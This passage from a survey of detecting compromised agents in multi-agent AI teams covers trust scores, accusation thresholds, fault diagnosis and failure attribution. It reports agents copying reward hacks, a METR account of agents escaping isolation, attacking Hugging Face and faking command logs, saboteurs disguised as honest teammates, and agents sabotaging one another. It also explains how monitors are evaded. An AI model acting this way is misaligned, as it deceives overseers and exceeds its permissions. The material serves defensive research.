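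The saboteur's average score was still between 0.42 and 0.51, about the same as a stranger's. The agents reported much less bad behavior by the saboteur than good behavior by the others, whose scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. A threshold well below 0.5 would therefore have missed the saboteur most of the time. Flagging the lowest-ranked agent instead would accuse someone even in an honest team. Accurate scores didn't lead to significantly more agreements unless the agents' instructions also explained how to use the scores.

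In both studies, the models knew they were supposed to assess their peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of whether models would do so without being told. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information comes from four scripted scouts. Each scout reports part of the truth, such as the speed of a route, but one lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the liar will eventually contradict an honest scout.

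Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models came closer to the best possible performance, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. When choosing routes, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, stayed near 0.85 accuracy even at the higher lying rates, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 0.62.

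The listener has little time to learn who lies. If the bad scout lies 30% of the time, it will tell only three or four lies in 12 decisions, and some of those may concern facts that no other scout reports. Having only one liar makes the test easier, though. Two liars who agreed on a story could contradict an honest scout, and the "learn who lies" strategy might then exclude that scout.

#### When the lone dissenter is right

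A companion test rewards agents for believing a teammate who disagrees with everyone else. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favor the worse option, but individual agents also hold private facts that should settle the choice in favor of the better one. The agents discuss the options and then vote. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Those other groups did worse than chance because the shared facts misled them. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

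Making agents less trusting of everyone would help in the scout test and hurt in the hiring test. Suppose three scouts say a road is clear and one says it is blocked. If the three have each seen the road, the fourth is probably lying or mistaken. Now suppose three agents prefer a job candidate because they have read the same résumé, while the fourth knows that the candidate was fired for fraud. The three opinions rest on a single piece of evidence, and the fourth agent has new information. An agent that discounts whatever the majority disputes will be wrong about the candidate, while one that readily believes dissenters will be wrong about the road.

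To do well in both tests, agents must consider how each teammate knows what it claims and how reliable it has been in the past. Trust scores can help agents judge reliability, but only if the teammates have dealt with one another before. Distrust may explain only part of the failure in the voting test. Anthropic notes that people in groups often don't mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree.

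### Credibility scores for teams with one answer

The beta formula needs to know whether each agent did its job well. When a team produces a single joint answer, someone first has to work out how much each member contributed to it. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) give every agent a credibility score that starts at a default such as 0.5 and changes after each question:

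new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The reward runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, the score of an agent that contributed 0.6 to a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.44, while the score of one that contributed 0.1 drops to 0.49. A saboteur that the team ignores therefore loses much less trust than an honest agent whose mistake everyone accepts.

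If the agents don't talk, the method can measure contributions with Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when its answer is added to each possible subset of the other answers. This value can be negative, which causes a problem in the formula as printed. If a saboteur contributes −0.5 to an answer with a reward of −1, the product is positive and the saboteur's credibility rises. The update works only if contributions measure how much influence an agent had, whether it helped or hurt. When agents do talk, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution.

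Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small language models in which three had instructions to introduce subtle errors. A coordinating model wrote the final answer, with or without seeing the credibility scores. With Qwen2.5 agents and random links, the scores raised accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains of 6 to 30 percentage points for every model and task, but the individual results range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51.

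On the GSM8K problems, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scores, even though most of the team was hostile. One likely reason is that honest agents sometimes persuaded the saboteurs to adopt the right answer, whereas a determined attacker would not be persuaded. The scores depend heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model as judge cut the Qwen team's accuracy on these problems by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if a team needs a very strong judge, it might be better to give the task to the judge.

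*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines each agent's reputation with a check of its current answer, so that an agent can't rely on its past record alone. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation. The system also limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

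The tests used teams of ten with three attackers. On competition math problems, MiniRep averaged 61.95% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven other methods, a version of the beta reputation system. But MiniRep also led the best alternative by 7.5 points when there were no attackers, so most of its advantage probably came from recognizing good answers rather than resisting attackers. On the other tasks, its results under attack ranged from slightly worse than the best alternative to slightly better.

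Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers that first earned a good reputation and then turned hostile. In eight such tests on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost in one. Its five wins were each by one to three tasks out of 100.

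## Pooling the suspicions of several observers

When several members watch the same teammate, they may disagree about whether to flag it. Many teams have no trusted coordinator to decide, and any of the accusers may be compromised. Weighting each accusation by the accuser's trust score doesn't solve this, because an attacker can take over a member with an excellent record. The team needs a rule that combines their flags into one decision and still works when some members lie.

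Kazari and colleagues (2025) suggest treating a teammate as compromised either as soon as any one observer flags it or once at least u observers have. In their experiments, a single flag was always enough for a teammate to be treated as compromised.

### How many accusers to require

Suppose nine members of a team of ten watch the tenth. Each has a 1% chance of flagging it in a clean episode and a 60% chance in an attacked one. The rates in the table hold if all nine are honest and err independently. The last two columns show how many of the nine would have to lie to defeat each rule.

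| Flags required | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Liars who could frame an honest teammate | Liars who could always protect a guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 99.97% | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.34% | 99.6% | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 97.5% | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 73% | 5 | 5 |

Requiring a second flag removes 96% of the false positives and misses very few additional attacks. If all ten members watch one another, the chance of wrongly flagging anyone in a clean episode falls from 60% to 3.4%. The gain would be smaller if the observers' errors were correlated. If all nine observers of a member always made the same mistakes, the false positive rate would be 1% and the detection rate 60%, however many flags the team required.

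Requiring more flags also delays the team's response. If five observers would flag an attack at steps 12, 14, 19, 30 and 45, a team that requires one flag acts at step 12, a team that requires three acts at step 19, and a team that requires all five waits until step 45 for the observer with the worst view.

The strongest reason to require several flags is to guard against false accusations. If one flag is enough, a single compromised member can have its honest teammates removed one after another, which may do more harm than any sabotage of its own. To prevent m compromised members from removing an honest teammate by themselves, a team must require at least m + 1 flags. In a team of n, the n − m honest members must also be able to supply that many flags without help, so n − m must be at least m + 1, and n at least 2m + 1.

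Pooling suspicions can fail even in a large team if few members see each teammate. In Pistonball, each piston watches only its neighbors. If one flag is enough to convict a piston, either neighbor can frame it. If the team requires two, either neighbor can protect a guilty piston by staying silent, and the pistons at the ends of the row can never be convicted because each has only one neighbor.

### Units that test one another

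Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted large machines to find their own faulty parts. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a machine as a set of units that test one another. Each test result is either "sound" or "faulty". A healthy tester is always right, while a faulty tester may give either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests. The task is to identify the faulty units from all the results, given that there are at most t of them.

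Suppose t is 1, so at most one unit is faulty, and units A and B accuse each other. Healthy units never accuse each other, so either A or B is faulty, but the two results don't show which. Now a third unit, C, tests both, clears A and accuses B. C must be healthy, because the one faulty unit is A or B. The team can therefore conclude that B is faulty without having to trust C in advance.

Preparata and colleagues prove that identifying up to t faulty units at once requires at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, the faulty half could clear one another and accuse the healthy half. The healthy half would do the same in reverse, and the results would look identical if the two halves changed places. (Control networks need a connectivity of 2k + 1 for a similar reason.)

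If at most t of 2t + 1 units are faulty and all the units test one another, the team can identify a group of healthy units. It looks for a loop of at least t + 1 units in which each one clears the next. Such a loop exists because at least t + 1 units are healthy, and healthy units clear one another. If any unit in the loop is healthy, its verdict is right, so the next one is healthy too, and so on around the loop. The loop is too large for all its members to be faulty, so they must all be healthy, and their verdicts on every other unit must be right.

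Each unit also needs at least t testers. With fewer, its testers could all be faulty, and the unit could be faulty too, without exceeding the limit of t faulty units. The team would have no reliable evidence of whether the unit is faulty.

Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. If four units are split into two pairs and each unit tests only its partner, they satisfy the conditions for t = 1. But if A and B are partners and accuse each other, no other unit has tested either of them, so the group can't tell which is faulty. In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved that the conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. For example, five units in a circle can identify any two faulty members if each tests the next two, which takes ten tests instead of the 20 needed if every unit tested every other.

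A team can manage with even fewer tests if it finds faulty units one at a time. Suppose each of the five units tests only the next one, unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, and every other result is "sound". If at most two units are faulty, unit 1 must be faulty, and unit 2 could be too, because only unit 1 has tested it. The team can replace unit 1 and test again. For 14 units with up to six faults, a design by Preparata and colleagues finds at least one faulty unit with 24 tests, while identifying all of them at once would take at least 84.

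A team can also accept some uncertainty about who is guilty. *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) studies systems that can locate up to t faulty units within a set of at most t + 1 units. If t is 1 and A and B accuse each other, that set is A and B, and a team that can spare a healthy member could suspend both. But a compromised member could then get any honest teammate suspended along with itself by accusing that teammate.

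### Testers that make mistakes

Honest observers that rely on a behavioral detector sometimes miss attacks and sometimes flag innocent teammates, so the assumption that a healthy tester is always right no longer holds. Suppose A watches B, B watches C, and C watches A. If healthy testers were always right, these three tests would be enough to identify one compromised member. But if B is compromised and A's detector misses it, B can falsely accuse C while C correctly clears A, and the only accusation is then against a healthy member.

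If healthy testers were always right, these results could only mean that C is guilty. B couldn't be guilty, because A would have accused it, and A couldn't be guilty, because C would have accused it. The team would remove C, which is honest, and keep the compromised member, and its reasoning would look like a proof.

More tests would reveal that something was wrong. If all three watched one another and A cleared C as well as B, no single culprit could explain the results. The team would know that at least one honest observer had made a mistake, but not which one. Such contradictions would be common. If nine honest observers each have an independent 60% chance of catching an attack, all nine catch it only 1% of the time.

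A team with error-prone detectors therefore has to weigh accusations as evidence. With the rates above, an honest observer's flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 60 (0.60/0.01), and its silence multiplies them by about 0.4 (0.40/0.99). Suppose one teammate in 1,000 is compromised, and two of three honest observers flag a particular teammate. If the observers make mistakes independently, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,450, which makes the probability of guilt 59%. But if the two accusers have the same view and always make the same mistakes, their flags count as one, so the factor is only 24 and the probability is 2.4%.

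### Sequential alarms with lying observers

Observers usually gather evidence step by step, so a compromised one can also choose when to raise or withhold an alarm. Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, study K sensors, of which at most M are compromised. The sensors could equally be team members watching one teammate. Each keeps a CUSUM total and reports to a central program. The attacker knows when the change happens and sees all the honest sensors' data. Fellouris and colleagues analyze three rules for raising the alarm:

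- **Alarm count.** The program waits until L totals have crossed a threshold, even at different times.
- **Vote.** It waits until L totals are above the threshold at the same time.
- **Low-Sum-CUSUM.** It adds up the L smallest totals and waits until the sum crosses a threshold.

For the alarm count and the vote, L must be at least M + 1, or the compromised observers could trigger an alarm by themselves. L also can't exceed the number of honest observers that see the change, or the compromised observers could block the alarm by staying silent.

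Low-Sum-CUSUM works best when L is K − M, which leaves the M largest totals out of the sum. Compromised observers then gain little by exaggerating. They can do more harm by reporting zero, because their zeros enter the sum and push out the M largest honest totals.

As in the delay bound for a single observer, γ is the mean number of steps between false alarms, here when the attackers do their best to cause them, and D is the KL divergence. If b honest observers see the change and b is greater than M, the worst-case average delay for large γ is about

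log(γ) / D for the alarm count with L = M + 1, and

log(γ) / ((b − M)D) for Low-Sum-CUSUM with L = K − M.

With nine observers, two compromised and seven honest ones who can all see the change, Low-Sum-CUSUM is about five times as fast when false alarms are very rare. The vote can match it to this level of approximation only if the team knows b. When there are just 2M + 1 observers and all the honest ones see the change, the alarm count is the best of the three at any false-alarm rate. Fellouris and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that no rule could improve on Low-Sum-CUSUM's approximate delay.

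The guarantees assume that honest observers receive independent data. Members who watch the same teammate see many of the same actions, so one odd but innocent action could raise all seven honest totals at once, and Low-Sum-CUSUM would count it seven times. Setting the threshold from healthy episodes would account for this but would slow detection somewhat. The alarm count is more robust in one respect, because M liars can't reach M + 1 alarms without at least one honest observer, whether or not the data are independent.

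A team without a central coordinator also has to ensure that all members count the same flags, because a Byzantine member could flag a teammate to half the team and tell the other half that the teammate is fine. A shared log that all members can read but not alter would prevent this.

### When the deviation becomes the norm

Every rule so far works only if the number of compromised members stays below some limit. If each of ten members had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of five or more being compromised at once would be about one in 40 million. But members that run the same model and read the same messages can go wrong together, and one member's misconduct can lead others to copy it.

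*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured such copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. The agents solved programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were instructed not to write code that cheated the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check.

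When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from problems that tempt every agent, but when Vaid controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat still raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that programs passing the visible tests are accepted.

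Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabeled programs from six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Detectors that compare teammates with one another fail as misconduct spreads, because each cheater stands out less from the team average. Suppose a share p of the team cheats, all cheaters have the same suspicion score, and all honest agents have the same lower score. A cheater's score is then √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the team average, and an honest agent's score is √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations below it.

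| Share cheating | Cheater's distance from average | Honest agent's distance from average |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 94% | 0.3 | 4.0 |

At Huang and colleagues' threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, cheaters escape detection once they make up more than 31% of the team. If the detector flags both unusually high and unusually low scores, it starts to flag the honest agents once cheaters make up more than 69%.

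An agent that compares only its neighbors can be misled when a much smaller share of agents cheats. If 30% of the agents in a network cheat and the cheaters are scattered at random, about 7% of agents will have at least four cheaters among their six neighbors. That figure would be higher if cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor, because the cheaters would form clusters.

Voting also fails, even if the cheaters never agree to protect one another. An agent that treats a cheat as accepted practice has no reason to report it, and a lone honest accuser looks like a member making a false accusation. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of Vaid's agents cheated when the record contained an unlabeled cheat, and 82% cheated when the cheat was labeled as accepted.

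*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a larger case of misconduct, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

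Among 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before the attack, participation in it rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and because they tended to help their peers.

The diagnosis theorem allows for at most 266 faulty members in a group of 533, but if over 90% were faulty, there would be at least 480. The records an observer would have checked weren't reliable either. METR found faked records of the agents' commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

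This doesn't mean that most agents in an ordinary team would join an attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that found the message channel were often looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. Copying explains only part of what happened, since these agents also shared a motive. METR also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and it describes those models as often unreliable.

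A fixed standard avoids the problem with peer comparison because it doesn't change with the team's behavior. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer checked each program against the rules and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers who then saw the cheats in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though the cheats were nearly always labeled as rejected. The reviewer ran the same model as the workers, so the model could recognize cheating that it was also prone to copy.

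Observers that run a different model from the rest of the team may be less likely to share the team's weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's trials and reported the faulty test every time. But the best model may depend on the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

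## Telling malice from faults, incompetence and unusual methods

Once a team agrees that a member is misbehaving, it still has to work out why. A forager that keeps walking away from the food may have a faulty sensor, be poorly trained, know of food its partners can't see, or be controlled by an attacker. An anomaly score depends only on the moves and what the observer sees, so it can't distinguish causes that produce the same moves.

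A more sensitive detector wouldn't help distinguish attacks from faults. Suppose it flags 90% of attacks and 90% of sensor faults, and faults are 20 times as common as attacks. A flag is then still 20 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack. False-positive rates usually don't reflect this problem, because they are measured on episodes with neither attacks nor faults.

Language-model teams have the same difficulty. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for such teams, links an agent's drift from its task to several possible causes: prompt injection, false entries in its memory, and hallucination, in which the model makes something up without any interference.

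### Evidence about the cause

Besides inferring which goal best explains a teammate's moves, an observer can check whether its errors tend to help a rival. If each error is equally likely to help or hurt the rival, at least nine out of ten will help it only about 1% of the time. But a fault can be just as one-sided. A sensor that always places food two cells too far west causes only westward errors, and a rival may happen to benefit from all of them. Errors that change direction when the rival's interests change are stronger evidence of malice.

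A saboteur also has reason to make mistakes where they do the most damage, such as at the heaviest food, or where nobody is watching. Incompetence can produce both patterns. Heavy food demands better timing, so a badly trained forager will fail there most, and an honest one out of sight gets no help from its partners. The observer can therefore compare the forager with honest agents doing the same jobs. If they fail at the heaviest food 20% of the time, a forager that fails 22% of the time isn't suspicious. Teams also tend to investigate only after damaging failures, so the errors they find will be damaging whatever the cause.

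An honest agent should improve when its partners point out a mistake, but it can't if the cause is a jammed wheel, and it shouldn't give in if it knows something they don't. A saboteur can accept every correction and make its next error somewhere else. The reasons an agent gives may therefore be more informative than whether it complies, provided its partners can check them.

Changing the test conditions can separate several causes at once. If engineers move the forager to a new part of the grid, a jammed wheel will still jam, while a gap in its training may no longer matter. Errors that stop whenever someone runs a test suggest an attacker that knows about the testing, but a loose cable could also produce this pattern. If the cable fails in one episode in ten, five test episodes in a row will have no errors 59% of the time.

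### Testing the observer's own model

Sometimes a teammate looks anomalous only because the observer's model of it is wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) devised a statistical test of such models in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* The observer starts with a hypothesis that gives a probability for each of the teammate's possible actions at every step, then tests whether a teammate following that hypothesis could plausibly have acted as this one did.

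In their example, the teammate has three possible actions. The last column shows the probability of the action taken divided by the highest probability at that step. The 2023 detector by Kazari and colleagues computes the same ratio, then takes its logarithm.

| Step | Action taken | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 |
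| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. If the hypothesis were right, the expected average would be 0.81, and a result of 0.47 or lower would occur about once in 300 such sequences.

Exact calculations like this become impractical over thousands of steps, so the test uses simulation:

1. It draws a reference sequence of actions from the hypothesis.
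2. It scores the teammate's actions and the reference sequence at every step, and averages the differences.
3. It draws more sequences from the hypothesis, such as 50, and compares each with the same reference. These comparisons show how large the differences get when the hypothesis is true.
4. It fits a curve to these differences, which may lean to one side. It then divides the curve's height at the teammate's result by its height at the peak, and rejects the hypothesis if the answer is below 0.01.

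Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat this ratio as an approximate p-value. For a symmetrical bell curve, it falls below 0.01 at about three standard deviations from the peak, so the test requires stronger evidence to reject a hypothesis than an ordinary test at the 1% level.

In simulations where the teammate's action probabilities were random at each step, most combinations of scores gave the right verdict nearly all the time. A score based only on how often the teammate took each action did badly by itself, because all the random teammates used every action about equally often over 10,000 steps, which made a wrong hypothesis look correct.

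The test often failed to reject a wrong hypothesis about a teammate that reacted to the observer, because the observer's choices had never prompted the behavior that the hypothesis predicted incorrectly. Accuracy improved when the observer acted at random, which revealed more of the teammate's behavior. Changing the situation may therefore be more useful than watching for longer, although few teams would want a member to act at random during a job.

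Rejecting a hypothesis about how a teammate behaves doesn't show that the teammate is hostile. The teammate may have changed, or the hypothesis may never have been right. Engineers could check which is true by running the same test on records from a time when they knew the teammate was healthy. The mistaken observer may even be the one hindering the team. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) shows that an agent with a wrong model of its partner can repeat useless actions forever while believing that they will complete the task.

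### Competent partners with different conventions

In the card game Hanabi, two excellent players who trained with different partners can look defective to each other. Players work together to build stacks of cards by color. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints about color or rank. Partners who train together often give these hints private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example that "blue" could mean "play your leftmost card".

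In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with the same method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

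A partner that uses a code its teammate doesn't know can look malicious, because its errors seem harmful, frequent and hard to correct. But if each agent scores about 24 when tested with its usual partner, the problem lies in the pairing and isn't evidence of malice.

Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, discourages private codes by randomly relabeling the colors for one of the partners. It looks for the policy

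π* = arg max E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabeling and J is the team's expected score. A code based on the word "blue" doesn't work if the partner's blue may be anyone's red. Other-play raised the average score between unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a second training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised it to 22.07.

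In a simpler game, a sensible choice can look like a mistake. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who do the same will match only one time in nine. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that strangers can single out. An observer that expects its teammate to go for the highest payoff would count that choice as an error.

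Avoiding conventions altogether can lower scores with familiar partners. In three-player Hanabi, agents in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) that used no conventions scored 20.5 with familiar partners and 20.4 with unfamiliar ones, while other-play agents scored 24.0 and 17.4. Conventions can also be written down. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write Hanabi programs to play with independently written partners that follow the same published conventions. These conventions allow different tactics and attitudes to risk, so an observer could use them to spot a broken rule but should still expect honest players to differ.

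#### Diagnosing failures between agents

Meir Kalech and Gal Kaminka developed coordination diagnosis for failures that arise between agents instead of inside one. Engineers specify which choices fit together, for example that two agents must do the same thing, or must not do the same thing at once. When the agents break these rules, the diagnosis looks for a small set of agents whose abnormal behavior would explain the violation.

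Suppose foragers A and C head for one item of food while B heads for another, and the rules require B to agree with each of them. An error by B alone would explain both violations, and so would errors by both A and C. Blaming B assumes fewer errors, but B may be the only one who noticed that the first item is gone. The team can use this kind of diagnosis to decide whom to question, but not to prove who was wrong.

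Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a low reward alone isn't enough to tell incompatible choices from one agent's poor play. They instead compare how much total reward each agent predicts from a given starting position. Agents that trained on a shared reward should predict about the same total. If one predicts 100 points and another predicts 20, they may be acting on contradictory predictions of what will happen. In most of the settings Gross and colleagues tested, choosing starting positions with such gaps exposed more failures than standard testing methods did.

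A team could use the same gap as evidence of a misunderstanding, but only if it had access to each agent's internal estimates. An attacker could also create such a gap by altering one agent's observations.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Language-model agents leave written records, so an investigator can search the records of a failed job for the step that caused the failure. In Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 systems, Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest when several errors qualify. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failures, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

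Later methods organize the record before a model judges it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps built on which earlier ones, because the step where a failure becomes visible often isn't the one that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separates agents that introduce an error from those that only pass it on, then has a model judge whether repairing each suspect step would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents backwards.

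The table gives the share of Who&When failures for which each method named the right agent or step. Records from teams assembled by an algorithm average 8.7 steps. The rest come from one hand-built team and average 51.6 steps. The 2025 row gives the best result in each column, regardless of method.

| Method | Told the right answer? | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
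|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | No | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | No | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

Accuracy has risen a lot since 2025, but the best methods still miss the decisive step in about two thirds of the hand-built team's failures. In a newer collection whose records average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends comparing such scores with a guess based only on a step's position, because a method can score well by learning where the labeled mistakes tend to occur.

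A successor, Who&When Pro, makes the labels more reliable. Its creators insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. The dataset contains 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs because attribution on them is already nearly perfect, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from how agents affect one another.

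Even a method that always identified the right agent would not reveal its motive, because both deliberate and accidental errors can be decisive. Examining many failures shows more reliably which agents cause trouble. All three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods made many mistakes on individual cases but correctly identified the agent that most often caused the hand-built team's failures. But an agent that fails repeatedly may be badly designed or compromised, so *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) argues that a diagnosis should also establish the type of failure and the mechanism behind it.

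### How much goes wrong without an attacker

Teams of language models fail often even when nobody interferes. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted these failures into 14 types in their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that their collection contains 1,642 records from seven kinds of system. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of more than 200 records attributed 41.8% of failures to poor specification, 36.9% to misalignment between agents and 21.3% to inadequate checking.

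Several of the 14 types look like sabotage, including withholding information, ignoring a teammate's input and drifting off task. The rarer an act is among honest agents, the more suspicion it should raise. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents, reports rates of 0.8% for withholding information and 7.4% for drifting off task. If honest agents in another team had these rates, and a saboteur did each of these things in 20% of its jobs, seeing an agent withhold information would multiply the odds of sabotage by 25, while seeing it drift off task would multiply them by less than 3.

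Some failures are mundane formatting errors. These made up between 22% and 57% of the errors, depending on the task, in one system that *MASLab* (2025) tested with a small model. Stronger models should make fewer of them, but the MAST paper, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argues that better models alone won't remove every type of failure, because capable members can still fail in a badly organized team.

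### Agents that hide their intent

A saboteur can imitate these ordinary failures. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed four attacks that each resemble a habit an honest agent might have, and put one attacker in a team of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows some of the effects in teams without a leader.

| Attack | Honest habit it resembles | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insisting on a defensible but inferior solution | Caution | Accuracy on exam questions fell from 85% to 73% |
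| Steering the team toward a different problem | Rethinking the question | Success on programming tasks fell from 84% to 51% |
| Presenting false claims as common knowledge | Being confidently mistaken | Success on programming tasks fell from 84% to 55% |
| Asking for endless checks | Thoroughness | The team used 68% more tokens on exam questions, with little loss of accuracy |

Their detector, AgentXposed, reads only what an agent says and does. A language model rates the agent from 1 to 10 on each of six personality traits, including honesty. If the ratings move too far from their starting values, the detector asks increasingly specific questions, based on an interrogation technique, and updates the ratings after each answer. Xie and colleagues report high accuracy in tests on exam questions, against all four attacks and two cruder ones.

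Like other detectors that look for change, AgentXposed can miss an agent that was hostile from the beginning, though comparing that agent with its teammates could still expose it. An honest agent may also change its tone or answer under persistent questioning, and the detector could wrongly treat that change as evidence of guilt.

### Conflicting orders mistaken for sabotage

Agents can also obstruct one another because they have incompatible orders. Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems included an experiment based on behavior the researchers had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of a model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Each copy had its own computer, and the program was on a fourth. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

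Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding its work on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage one another's programs and access, sometimes disguising what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

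The agents that made peace had recognized that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They often left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic links the worst behavior, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. The more capable Mythos models were still often aggressive at first, locking the other agents out and reversing this later.

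An agent looking for signs of malice would have seen the others repeatedly undo its work to their own advantage, even after it restored what they had changed. By the time the agents were deliberately damaging one another's work, the suspicion of sabotage was correct, even though none of them had started with a hostile goal. Asking the others about their orders at the start could have exposed the conflict before it escalated, though an agent can't always count on an honest answer.

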